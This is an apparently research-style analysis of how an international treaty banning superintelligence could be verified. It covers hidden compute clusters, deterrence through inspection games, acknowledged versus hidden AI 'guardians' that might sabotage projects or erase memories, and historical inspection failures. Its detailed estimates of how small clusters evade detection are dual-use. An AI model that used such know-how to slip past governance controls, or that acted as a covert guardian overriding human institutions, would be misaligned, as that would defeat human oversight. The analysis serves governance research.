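Member states would also enforce the rules. Except in an emergency, they would start with measures such as sanctions. If these failed, a state with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb it. The state would have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to overthrow a government.

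The draft lists the December 1998 air strikes on Iraq as one precedent for attacks. About half the targets of those strikes were part of Saddam's regime, so the draft's ban on overthrowing governments is a sensible response. However, the Executive Council would judge whether an attack had been proper only afterwards, and the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

### How small a hidden project could be

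MIRI's draft estimates how long clusters of different sizes would take to complete a banned training run, and how hard each would be to find:

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Chance of finding the cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Good: satellites can see the buildings and power lines |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably good, by the same methods |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear: satellites help only a little |
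| 100 | 117 days | Becoming poor: sales records, smuggling investigations and informers matter most |
| 16 | 2 years | Poor |

The chips in a cluster of 100 use about 70 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out in an ordinary factory. There may also be plenty of unrecorded chips. The drafters think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least 1,000 such clusters.

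The treaty's timetable suggests that the smallest clusters will be hard to register. The text allows 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips, but according to an appendix, registering clusters of about that size is expected to take until the second year.

A large hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a banned run in little more than a day, while inspectors were still waiting for the host's 24 hours to run out. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative*, an article on arms control and AI, that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He recommends monitoring during training.

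### Why the limits wear away

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The MIRI draft takes the historical rate to be a threefold fall each year. At that rate, work that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need less than 10²² in about 4.2 years, because

years = log(10²⁴ ÷ 10²²) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2

A project that the draft bans today would then be small enough to need no permission at all, unless somebody had lowered the limits.

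Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, citing research from 2024. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60 times a year, based on how little computing newer models needed to match each level of ability. That figure depends on subjectively chosen weights, but it measures catching up, which is what matters for inspection because the worry is that a small group will repeat what a large company has already done.

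The choice of rate makes a great difference to how long the limits last:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | From 10²⁴ to 10²² operations | From 16 chips to one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 4 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 8 months |

The right-hand column shows how soon the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to a single one to keep the same ability out of reach. After that, inspectors would have to start inspecting ordinary computers. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that controlling AI through computing hardware would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

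There is some evidence that small projects benefit less than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If that is right, someone with 16 chips gets much less than the average improvement, and a ban on large runs would itself slow the measured progress. The finding rests partly on extrapolation, though, so it would be risky to base a treaty on it.

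Progress also comes in jumps. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Inspectors might not hear about the next such discovery until someone has used it.

The number of chips is growing too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. If that continued for four years, the quarterly total would be nearly 40 times as large, and inspectors would have far more hardware to track.

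The draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. The technical body can also test newly trained models to see whether the limits are still low enough. These are good provisions, but they no longer help once the limit is low enough to cover a single computer. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it would be morally undesirable to try.

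### From chips to people

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on training spread across many sites. States would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited parts of this research. Medical diagnosis and other specialised uses would remain legal.

Some of the efficiency gains would be hard to classify. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* counts better filtering of training data as an efficiency gain, and a company might filter its data for innocent reasons.

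Inspectors cannot count ideas, so the draft provides for oversight of researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or who now worked in "adjacent areas", monitor their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website would also let officials monitor researchers' "whereabouts".

The draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country but sets no limit on interviews, and its technical body decides which research to restrict. The drafters estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies. Roughly 70,000 people attend the main conferences, about a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and at least several million have basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft does not propose to watch all of them. But as the computing needed falls,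 more of them could do something dangerous with the machines they already have, so the reason for watching the researchers at top companies gradually extends to everyone who attends the main conferences.

The drafters acknowledge that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. This argument supports having some agreement, but it does not show that officials need to know where a researcher is at any given time.

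The precedent they cite for monitoring jobs is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which helped to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. An AI agreement could take a similar, gentler approach by funding other work for researchers whose projects it had closed.

The draft rules could also treat people somewhat like sites. They might list the past projects that make someone eligible for an interview, cap the number of interviews, limit the questions, and remove a person's name after some years. Such a list would miss a talented newcomer, much as a register of data centres misses an undeclared one. To miss nobody, an acknowledged guardian would have to watch far more people than any published list could name.

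### What inspectors can confirm at a data centre

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that inspectors could check the location of declared chips with existing technology. A state would report its data centres, inspectors would look for a random sample of the listed chips, and cameras would monitor for any being removed.

Scher and Thiergart were much less hopeful about undeclared data centres, except perhaps those with more than 50,000 chips. AI chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommended following new chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. But millions of chips were already in use, and as far as they knew, nobody had kept a central record of them.

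Inspectors could check what declared chips are computing by repeating part of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust and comparing the results. Few such computers exist, because each side must be sure that the other has not tampered with the machine and cannot steal from it.

A simpler method is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answer is only a little text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The group could then answer users' questions but not efficiently join a larger training run, and inspectors would not need to read any code.

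This is about the closest AI equivalent to counting warheads under a cover, but it fits badly with MIRI's limits. By the draft's figures, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations on their own in about three months, so the groups would have to be much smaller.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared from undeclared computing, much as nuclear inspectors separate correctness from completeness. For declared computing, inspectors must check that the description is accurate and that the work obeys the rules. They must also look for unreported work on declared chips and for undeclared chips. A cheat will choose the weakest of these checks. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching secret work at a declared site but only a 20% chance of finding a secret site, the regime has about a 20% chance of catching a cheat who uses a secret site.

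Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of checking. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the connections between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The best technical methods would protect secrets well. For example, a company could put its model into a sealed computer that reported only whether the model had passed a test. But cheats could probably get round the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. The methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation, so an agreement signed soon would depend heavily on whistleblowers and interviews, even if algorithms stopped improving.

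The sealed computer would leave some risks to secrecy. Daley warns that a series of summary reports could still reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a state must consider what future software might infer from data it hands over today.

The nuclear record once looked more encouraging. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest system of each type, although weaker predecessors had missed undeclared sites. But there had been only a few known attempts at serious cheating, so the systems had been tested little, and the record would not include undiscovered failures. His practical advice holds up better. Each strong system followed a weaker one, so governments could begin with a limited regime and expand it when they had the will.

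Baker was writing about AI training on thousands of specialised chips. Two years later, he and his colleagues thought that limiting computing probably could not keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They suggested using inspections to understand new abilities early, so that others could prepare defences before the abilities spread. That is a reasonable aim for governments, but a guardian would need to do more.

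### Whose inspectors?

In April 2026 Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held a research event on what arms control could teach AI governance. Two of the teams used the Centre's database of 99 verification mechanisms, from treaties dated 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that in treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In treaties with more members, institutions such as the IAEA did the inspecting in nearly half the cases. Institutions also handled nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the database. These counts describe what governments agreed to and don't measure how well it worked.

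Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari conclude in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that a worldwide AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, because hundreds of states cannot easily arrange to inspect one another and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The MIRI draft fits this conclusion awkwardly, since it seeks members everywhere but gives the most important inspections to two of them.

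The draft also forbids interference with other states' satellites and sensors. The Uppsala database contains ten such clauses, all from treaties between two states. MIRI does point to similar wording in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has many members but has never taken effect.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe three problems with comparing AI inspection to arms control. Inspectors can test for sarin, which has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This slightly overstates the difference, since chemical inspectors also visit ordinary factories whose products could contribute to weapons. The harder problem is that an AI inspector may have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, which can't be settled by testing a physical sample.

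Recruiting inspectors is another difficulty, because international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. AI also changes much faster than chemical weapons, so its inspection procedures might need revision every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical procedures from 1997 still largely work.

Under one proposal, unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so that nobody has to accuse a powerful state. This could avoid the reluctance that has left the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections unused. But the trigger would depend on continuous data about electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and most of the people in those data would have nothing to do with forbidden AI.

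### Evaluators already inside the companies

No agreement of this kind is in force. A small number of outside evaluators work inside two American companies, but only by invitation.

In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced on 15 October that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. METR writes its own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto, although it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

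In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (2026) announced agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay might matter a good deal if the finding concerned a model about to go on sale.

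These evaluators can learn things about a company that satellites would not show. But they have no right to visit a competitor or search for an undeclared data centre. Comparing them to bank examiners also overstates their authority, because a bank cannot choose whether to be examined.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would make the comparison more accurate. Their access would rest on law, and the government would presumably control what they published. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a domestic precedent. As MIRI's draft notes, it keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States.

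According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), the bill would also let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. By 4 December it had one Republican backer, and Congress had not passed it. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, it would drop by about four fifths over those 18 months.

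## Open or secret inspection: what deters a violator

A guardian would do better to deter people from building a rival AI than to rely on catching everyone who tries, because it might miss an attempt. Since the early 1960s, when the American arms control agency commissioned some of the first studies, mathematicians have worked out how often inspectors must look to make cheating not worthwhile. Their models, called inspection games, also help to compare an open guardian with a hidden one.

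### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a state gains g if it cheats and inspectors miss it, loses b if they catch it, and gets zero if it obeys. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings on average

(1 − p)g − pb

This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

p > g / (g + b)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives this threshold for arms control and a similar one for ticket checks on Munich's public transport. For ticket checks, the chance of a check should equal the fare divided by the fine. If a ticket costs 3 euros and the fine is 60 euros, checking one passenger in 20 is enough.

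If g is 1 and b is 4, the threshold is 20%, so inspectors could miss almost four in five violations and still give a calculating state a reason to obey. If g is 99 and b is 1, the threshold is 99%.

The loss b matters only if somebody imposes it, as Iklé argued. If governments punish only one detected violation in ten and let the other violators keep their gains, then even inspectors who catch every violation create only a 10% chance of punishment, which is below the 20% threshold.

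### When the prize is very large

A race for superintelligence may resemble the 99% case. A state that secretly built a superintelligence and kept control of it might gain a lasting advantage over every other state. Scher and Thiergart point out that the developer gets most of the benefits while the catastrophic risks fall on all of humanity, so a selfish state would weigh its whole gain against only part of the danger. The possible penalty is also smaller, since other states may be unable to punish one that has succeeded.

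Harsher penalties would help less than one might hope. To lower the threshold from 99% to 50%, the penalty b would have to rise from 1 to 99, making it as bad for the state as winning the race would be good. Even then, a state that tried anyway would succeed about half the time.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries, one about six months behind the other. In the main example, a country that secretly breaks the pause gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side finds out in time. A violator therefore expects a net loss only if the chance of timely detection is above 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. But at that level of detection, a violator would still succeed 68% of the time. That may be tolerable between governments that mostly want to obey, but it is far too high for a guardian that must not miss a single violation.

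With a prize this large, stopping a project in time matters more than punishing its builder afterwards. If the guardian shuts the project down before it succeeds, the builder gets nothing, whatever the penalty. So p in the formula should be the chance of detecting the project while there is still time to stop it. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) calls the longest acceptable delay the "critical time".

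In Gan's model, the time a secret project needs to catch up shrinks during a pause, because both countries keep adding chips and a project that starts later has more computing power. The country behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years of perfect compliance. Inspectors would then have to work about twice as fast to keep the same chance of detection. Gan chose the values for illustration, but the time would plausibly shrink in any pause that lets computing power accumulate.

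The response to a violation also has to be credible. In Gan's model, a country that discovers a violation can respond only by resuming development itself. In one version, racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so that country would rather keep waiting, and no amount of monitoring deters a violator during the first six months. After that, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible.

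A guardian could avoid this problem by disabling the project instead of racing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will also disable each other's projects, though *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds it unclear whether such deterrence would increase the risks of nuclear escalation and of misaligned AI.

Inspections can also reduce what a violator stands to gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes it harder for a state that breaks an agreement to build a large lead. If a violator could gain only 4 instead of 99, with b still at 1, the threshold would fall from 99% to 80%.

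### What an inspector gains by announcing its rate

Inspectors have interests of their own. Visits cost money, and even a violation they catch is a failure of a treaty meant to prevent violations. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the inspector's first and the state's second:

| | State obeys | State cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector visits | −1, 0 | −3, −4 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −12, 1 |

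The state's payoffs are the same as in the 20% case. If the two sides choose at the same time, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the state always obeyed, the inspector would save money by staying away. The state would then cheat, the inspector would start visiting, and the state would go back to obeying.

In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, both sides choose at random. The inspector visits 20% of the time, which makes cheating and obeying equally good for the state. The state cheats 10% of the time, which makes visiting and staying away equally good for the inspector. It loses an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 by visiting and 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 by staying away. The state therefore still cheats sometimes, and the inspector misses four fifths of the cheating.

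Now suppose the inspector first announces that it will visit 21% of the time, and the state believes it. Cheating would give the state an average payoff of 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05, so it obeys. The inspector's average loss falls from 1.2 to 0.21, though it visits only slightly more often than before. The state is no worse off, since it still averages zero.

This idea goes back to Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*. He noticed that an inspector can announce how often it will inspect, whereas a state that has promised to obey cannot openly threaten to break its promise. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in their survey *Inspection Games*, call such an announcement leadership and show that it applies naturally to inspection. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*,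 write that international safeguards systems already use the principle.

The announcement is hard to make believable. Once the state obeys, every visit looks like a waste of money, but skipping visits gives the state a reason to cheat again. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2016) describes a "roulette wheel", a random device that decides when to inspect and whose odds the state can verify. Without such a device, the inspector needs a reputation. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that a defender can build one when others observe it over time.

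An acknowledged guardian could both catch violators and deter them. A hidden guardian could only catch them, because a state that had never heard of it would behave as if the inspection probability p were zero, whether the guardian inspected 21% of the time or 90%.

### Rate, time and place

A guardian can announce how often it inspects without announcing when or where. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) notes that most security game models assume an attacker knows how likely each target is to be guarded but cannot see which ones are guarded that day. That assumption did not always hold in Munich, where habitual fare dodgers often recognised ticket inspectors before the inspectors could check anyone. In Avenhaus's model, fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 they covered only about half, and Avenhaus gives this recognition as one reason.

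Avenhaus also compares checks that a state can see happen with checks that it cannot. Suppose inspectors make one check during the year and a thorough one at the end, and a violator gains more the longer it goes undetected. If the state can see the first check happen, the best date for that check is the middle of the year. The state can then cheat either before the check or after it, and in both cases it goes undetected for half a year. To deter the state, the penalty must outweigh the gain from half a year of undetected cheating.

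Avenhaus recounts that the mathematician H. Diamond analysed the case in which the state cannot tell when it is being checked. The inspector can then choose a random date in the first 63% of the year. If the checks make no errors, the penalty needed to deter cheating is only 37% of what a year's cheating is worth. A state always notices when inspectors arrive, but it might not notice a guardian reading records that data centres have already handed over.

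A published quota of visits can undo this advantage. In von Stengel's model, a state that knows how many visits the inspector has obeys while any remain and cheats once they run out. If the inspector has one visit a year, which can happen in any of the twelve months, and the penalty is four times the gain from cheating, the inspector's best plan is to visit with a 1-in-16 chance in each of the first eleven months and a 5-in-16 chance in December. In 69% of years, the inspector will have used the visit before December, and the state can then cheat safely.

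The cap of 20 challenge inspections a year in MIRI's draft treaty has the same weakness. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall inspection frequency and use a public random device. If each month carried a separate 21% chance of inspection, the state would never have a safe month, but the inspector would make two and a half visits a year on average instead of one.

A New Zealand speed camera trial offers some practical evidence for announcing a programme while hiding its locations. Police publicised the programme but hid the cameras. Speeds and crashes fell on open roads generally, whereas visible cameras worked mainly near the signed sites. The trial could not separate the effect of hiding the cameras from that of the rest of the programme.

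### The case for a hidden guardian

A violator who knows the inspection rules can use them to avoid being caught. Iraq hid its nuclear work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and a group that knows the guardian registers clusters of more than 16 chips might spread its work over clusters of 15. People who do not know anyone is watching take fewer precautions, so a hidden guardian might detect a larger share of the projects that people start.

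Suppose a hidden guardian catches 95% of violators, while an acknowledged guardian catches only 60% because violators hide more carefully. If 20 groups try under the hidden guardian, one succeeds on average. The acknowledged guardian does better only if it deters enough groups that two or fewer try.

If g is 1 and b is 4, a 60% chance of detection is three times the threshold, and calculating builders would all give up. If g is 99 and b is 1, the same 60% chance is far too low to deter anyone, and eight of the 20 projects would succeed. Openness is therefore an advantage only if the guardian can raise the chance of detection above the threshold, or close enough to it to deter most builders. This is a serious objection to an acknowledged guardian, because the threshold is likely to be highest in a race for superintelligence.

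Rumours of a hidden guardian may deter people too. If many projects failed for no apparent reason, builders would suspect interference. A builder who thought there was a 50% chance that a guardian existed, and a 95% chance that it would catch a project if it did, would put the risk of detection at about 48%. That would be enough to deter the builder in the 20% case but not in the 99% case. Builders who believed the rumour would also hide their work, so the guardian would lose much of the benefit of secrecy. It also could not correct a rumour that understated its abilities.

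Disclosing inspection locations can make sense when inspectors are scarce. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that when there are few police, drivers should be told where they are, since this will at least prevent speeding on those roads. When police are plentiful or fines are high, keeping the locations secret is better because drivers will then obey everywhere.

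Suppose violators are deterred only if the chance of inspection is at least 20%, and inspectors can make ten visits among 100 sites. A secret draw from all the sites gives each a 10% chance of a visit and deters nobody. Announcing that the ten visits will go to 40 named sites raises the chance at each of those sites to 25%, so those 40 obey. That would be a good result for road safety, but not for a guardian, because a rival AI project could go to one of the other 60 sites.

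*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that occasional bursts of heavy policing can also be part of the best strategy, and finds some support in Belgian traffic data. A guardian could use unpredictable bursts of inspection against training runs that last for months, but they would do little against a run that a large hidden cluster finishes in a day.

### Informants and visits outside the list

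An acknowledged guardian can raise the chance of detection without relying on its list of declared sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 promising mechanisms and treats covert projects as a separate target. Challenge inspections let the guardian inspect undeclared buildings it suspects, so a project that stays off the list can still be caught. The chance of detection has to be high enough to deter a violator even where detection is least likely, since a violator would choose that location.

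The guardian could also pay people to report forbidden work. If a project employs 30 people and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 79%. If a reward and a promise of protection raise each person's chance to 15%, the chance of at least one report exceeds 99%, which is enough to deter even a violator pursuing the very large prize. A hidden guardian could not advertise a reward, and nobody would know where to report.

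This estimate is optimistic, because a secret project would choose loyal people and watch them closely. With only five people, each with the same 15% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 56%. Informants are therefore most useful against large projects. As the computing needed for a dangerous AI falls, more projects could be small. Rewards also attract false reports, so the guardian would have to check a tip before acting on it.

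### False alarms

So far an obedient state has had nothing to fear from inspectors. If inspectors sometimes accuse the innocent, obeying is worth less and the threshold rises. Let α be the chance of a false alarm and f its cost to an innocent state. Avenhaus's condition then becomes

p > (g + αf) / (g + b)

If g is 1, b is 4, and an innocent state faces a 20% chance of a false alarm with a loss of 3, the threshold rises from 20% to 32%. If the guardian apologises quickly and pays compensation, reducing that loss to 0.5, the threshold falls to 22%. Treating innocent states carefully is therefore fair and also makes deterrence easier.

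False alarms also bring back the problem of two sides choosing at once. In Avenhaus's model, the state no longer always obeys if the inspector only decides whether to check. Leadership solves this too, because an inspector that always checks and credibly announces its test's sensitivity in advance can choose a level at which the state obeys.

If violators stood to gain a very large prize, a guardian would want a very sensitive test, and most of its alarms would probably be false. Suppose there are 10,000 data centres and two of them are doing forbidden work. A test that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites would produce about 102 alarms, of which about 100 would be false.

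An acknowledged guardian could respond to each alarm by asking the operator for an explanation or visiting the site. A hidden guardian could look again in secret, but it could not question the operator. If it sabotaged every site that set off an alarm, it would damage about 100 innocent businesses, which would not know whom to complain to.

### Violators who misjudge the odds

The threshold applies only if violators know the odds of being caught and weigh them correctly, and many people do not. In *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2020), Dušek and Traxler used speed camera data to follow more than a million cars. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and their rate of reoffending by 70%, while higher fines added little. Drivers who already knew the odds would have learned much less from a ticket.

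States have analysts and rarely make such decisions, so they may not behave like drivers. But if states, like drivers, learn from enforcement they can see, a guardian should publicise the projects it stops. Tegmark's gatekeeper would do the opposite by erasing researchers' memories of their progress, so the same researchers might try again.

The gain is also uncertain, and what matters is how large the violator believes it to be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a state may prefer a moratorium out of self-interest if it thinks losing control of a superintelligence would be costly enough. Their model gives racing a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version, a state certain to win the race would gain

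0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C

where 1 is the value of a safe victory, C is the cost of catastrophe, and not racing is worth zero. Racing pays unless the state thinks catastrophe would be more than 5.7 times as bad as victory would be good.

A state that fears catastrophe that much does not need to be deterred. The states still tempted to cheat would be those that think the danger is small or are confident they can control what they build, and they might act as if g were 99 even if its true value were negative. An acknowledged guardian could try to change their minds by publishing evidence of the danger, but it would have to leave out anything that helped people build the forbidden AI.

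Announcing the guardian would not deter every violator. A ruler who expects to lose power anyway has little to fear from a penalty, so b is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. A small group that wanted a catastrophe would not care about punishment. An acknowledged guardian has to find these violators' projects and stop them in time, just as a hidden one does.

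## What a superintelligent inspector would change

When no penalty can deter a builder, a guardian has to find hidden sites in time, which is the job past inspectors did worst. Those inspectors were few, and they worked for organisations whose members had vetoes and loyalties of their own. A superintelligence might have neither weakness. But some sites stayed hidden for reasons that had little to do with the inspectors' ability, so a cleverer inspector under the same rules would probably have missed them too.

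### Which failures a guardian would avoid

The regimes that actually operated failed in different ways:

| Regime | Missed sites | Leaks | Detection without response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear safeguards in Iraq, to 1991 | Most of a weapons programme, partly beside the inspected buildings | None known | Did not arise, because inspectors detected nothing |
| Nuclear safeguards in North Korea, 1992–2006 | Two suspected waste stores that inspectors could not enter | None known | More than 13 years from the report of a breach to broad sanctions |
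| Nuclear safeguards in Iran, to 2026 | Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, until outsiders exposed them | Alleged by Iran, not proved | Almost 15 months from the 2025 finding to a report to the Security Council |
| Chemical weapons inspection in Syria, 2013–2024 | A production facility, munitions and stores | None known | Loss of a vote after seven years |
| New START, 2011–2026 | None known, but inspectors had no right to look | None known | Russia kept inspectors out, and the United States withheld data |
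| Compelled inspection in Iraq, 1991–2003 | Few of importance after 1995 | American spying on the regime | Years of obstruction, then a war over weapons that no longer existed |

Vetoes and hesitation explain most of the last column, and a guardian with its own means of enforcement would have neither. But the 2003 invasion of Iraq is a warning about removing those obstacles, because it went ahead without a detection. The governments that wanted to give inspectors more time turned out to be right. A guardian that wrongly concluded that a state was hiding a rival AI project would face no such opposition.

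The leak in Iraq came from divided loyalty. A guardian that gathered its own information could avoid this problem, unless it served the government that built it.

Inspectors have missed sites for different reasons. In Syria they were short of staff, and took 14 months to visit just over 20 of the more than 100 suspected locations. A guardian with enough robots might do it in a week. At Tuwaitha, however, the inspectors could see hundreds of buildings but had the right to enter only a few. A superintelligence bound by the same rules might have inferred more from the power lines and the number of people arriving for work, but it could not have entered any more of the buildings.

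### Who found the hidden sites

The nuclear rules could be that narrow partly because others were looking for secret plants. According to Baker, experts believe the negotiators of the 1972 text expected national intelligence agencies to find and report them.

Outsiders found several of the undeclared sites. An Iranian exile group exposed Natanz. Western intelligence discovered Fordow, and Iran was forced to put it under safeguards after it was publicly exposed in 2009, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report*. Israel bombed Al-Kibar in Syria in 2007 (Carnegie Endowment, 2013), and the IAEA concluded only years later that the building had very likely been a reactor. In North Korea, the inspectors' own samples showed that the declaration was false, but American satellites found the suspected waste stores.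 Baker judges that tips from intelligence agencies "appear to be irreplaceable" to the IAEA, which has no comparably thorough process of its own for finding undeclared sites.

*Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) describes the problems this dependence has caused. Russian diplomats began to call the agency's methods "intelligence-driven", and Iran's ambassador said Western countries wanted to use them to enter the national security domain of weaker states. A government that supplies a photograph of another country's secret site will first blur it to hide what its cameras can do, which makes the picture harder to authenticate. In late 2012, officials from a country critical of Iran leaked a document about nuclear weapon yields to the Associated Press to strengthen their case against the Iranian programme. Hibbs thought the agency had probably already seen the document and argued internally about whether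 it was genuine.

The most serious objection to a guardian that watches only what is on a published list is that bounded inspection worked as well as it did because it relied on others who watched without those bounds. A guardian that relied on national spies would inherit their biases. If it did the spying itself, its published limits would describe only part of what it did.

The objection is somewhat weaker than it looks, because some outside sources were less intrusive than others. Satellites photograph roofs and roads, and a treaty can state that. Defectors volunteer and need only a safe way to make contact. Intercepted telephone calls and agents inside ministries are much harder to limit. A guardian could publish rules for satellite images, invite informants and give up interception, accepting that it would miss some of what spies would have found. Outsiders rarely know how much it would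 miss, because intelligence agencies seldom explain how they found a site.

Informants might fill part of the gap. As *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out, a data centre involves cooling technicians and hardware vendors as well as AI researchers, and any of them might know about a secret one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes offering asylum to informants and their families, and suggests an American programme for reporting securities fraud as a model. That programme pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

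### Watching power, chips and buildings

A guardian might avoid spying on people if it could watch physical things that every rival AI project needs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, tested this idea against eight proposals for international agreements. They divided the work into tracking new chips, controlling the chips in declared buildings, and finding hidden chips that already exist. The first two remain feasible, in their view, even if the agreement has to cover quite small clusters. Finding hidden chips does not, because a small cluster looks like many other things:

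| H100-equivalent chips | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Places to tell it apart from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled machines | 335 to 1,325 large data centres, plus some factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Up to 30,000 data centres, plus many ordinary buildings |
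| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning, on a 12-metre container | Millions of mid-size businesses |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below. They did not study laptops or gaming computers, and for their figures on hidden sites they assumed that nobody is trying to hide. They do not think inspectors could rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if somebody were trying to hide it.

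Superintelligence would help with some of this. By one estimate, about 20.2 million advanced AI chips exist, public sources link 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. A guardian that could reconcile every invoice and shipping record might shrink that last number a good deal, but it could not learn from a photograph of a container what the photograph does not show. If it then had to visit every place where the untraced chips might be, inspecting 1,325 large data centres once a year would take fewer than four visits a day, while inspecting a million businesses would take about 2,700. A guardian might manage that many, but it would then be inspecting ordinary economic activity.

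Chip supply is the better thing to watch. One company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and one firm makes the most advanced lithography machines for chip factories. If a guardian tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, and the guardian would only have to search for chips that had gone missing before the agreement began.

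*Introducing Plan A* (2026) suggests how large that stock might be. It describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips. The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If the total is 20.2 million, the missing 1.5% is about 300,000 chips. At the speeds given in MIRI's draft treaty, that many H100s could complete a banned training run in about an hour.

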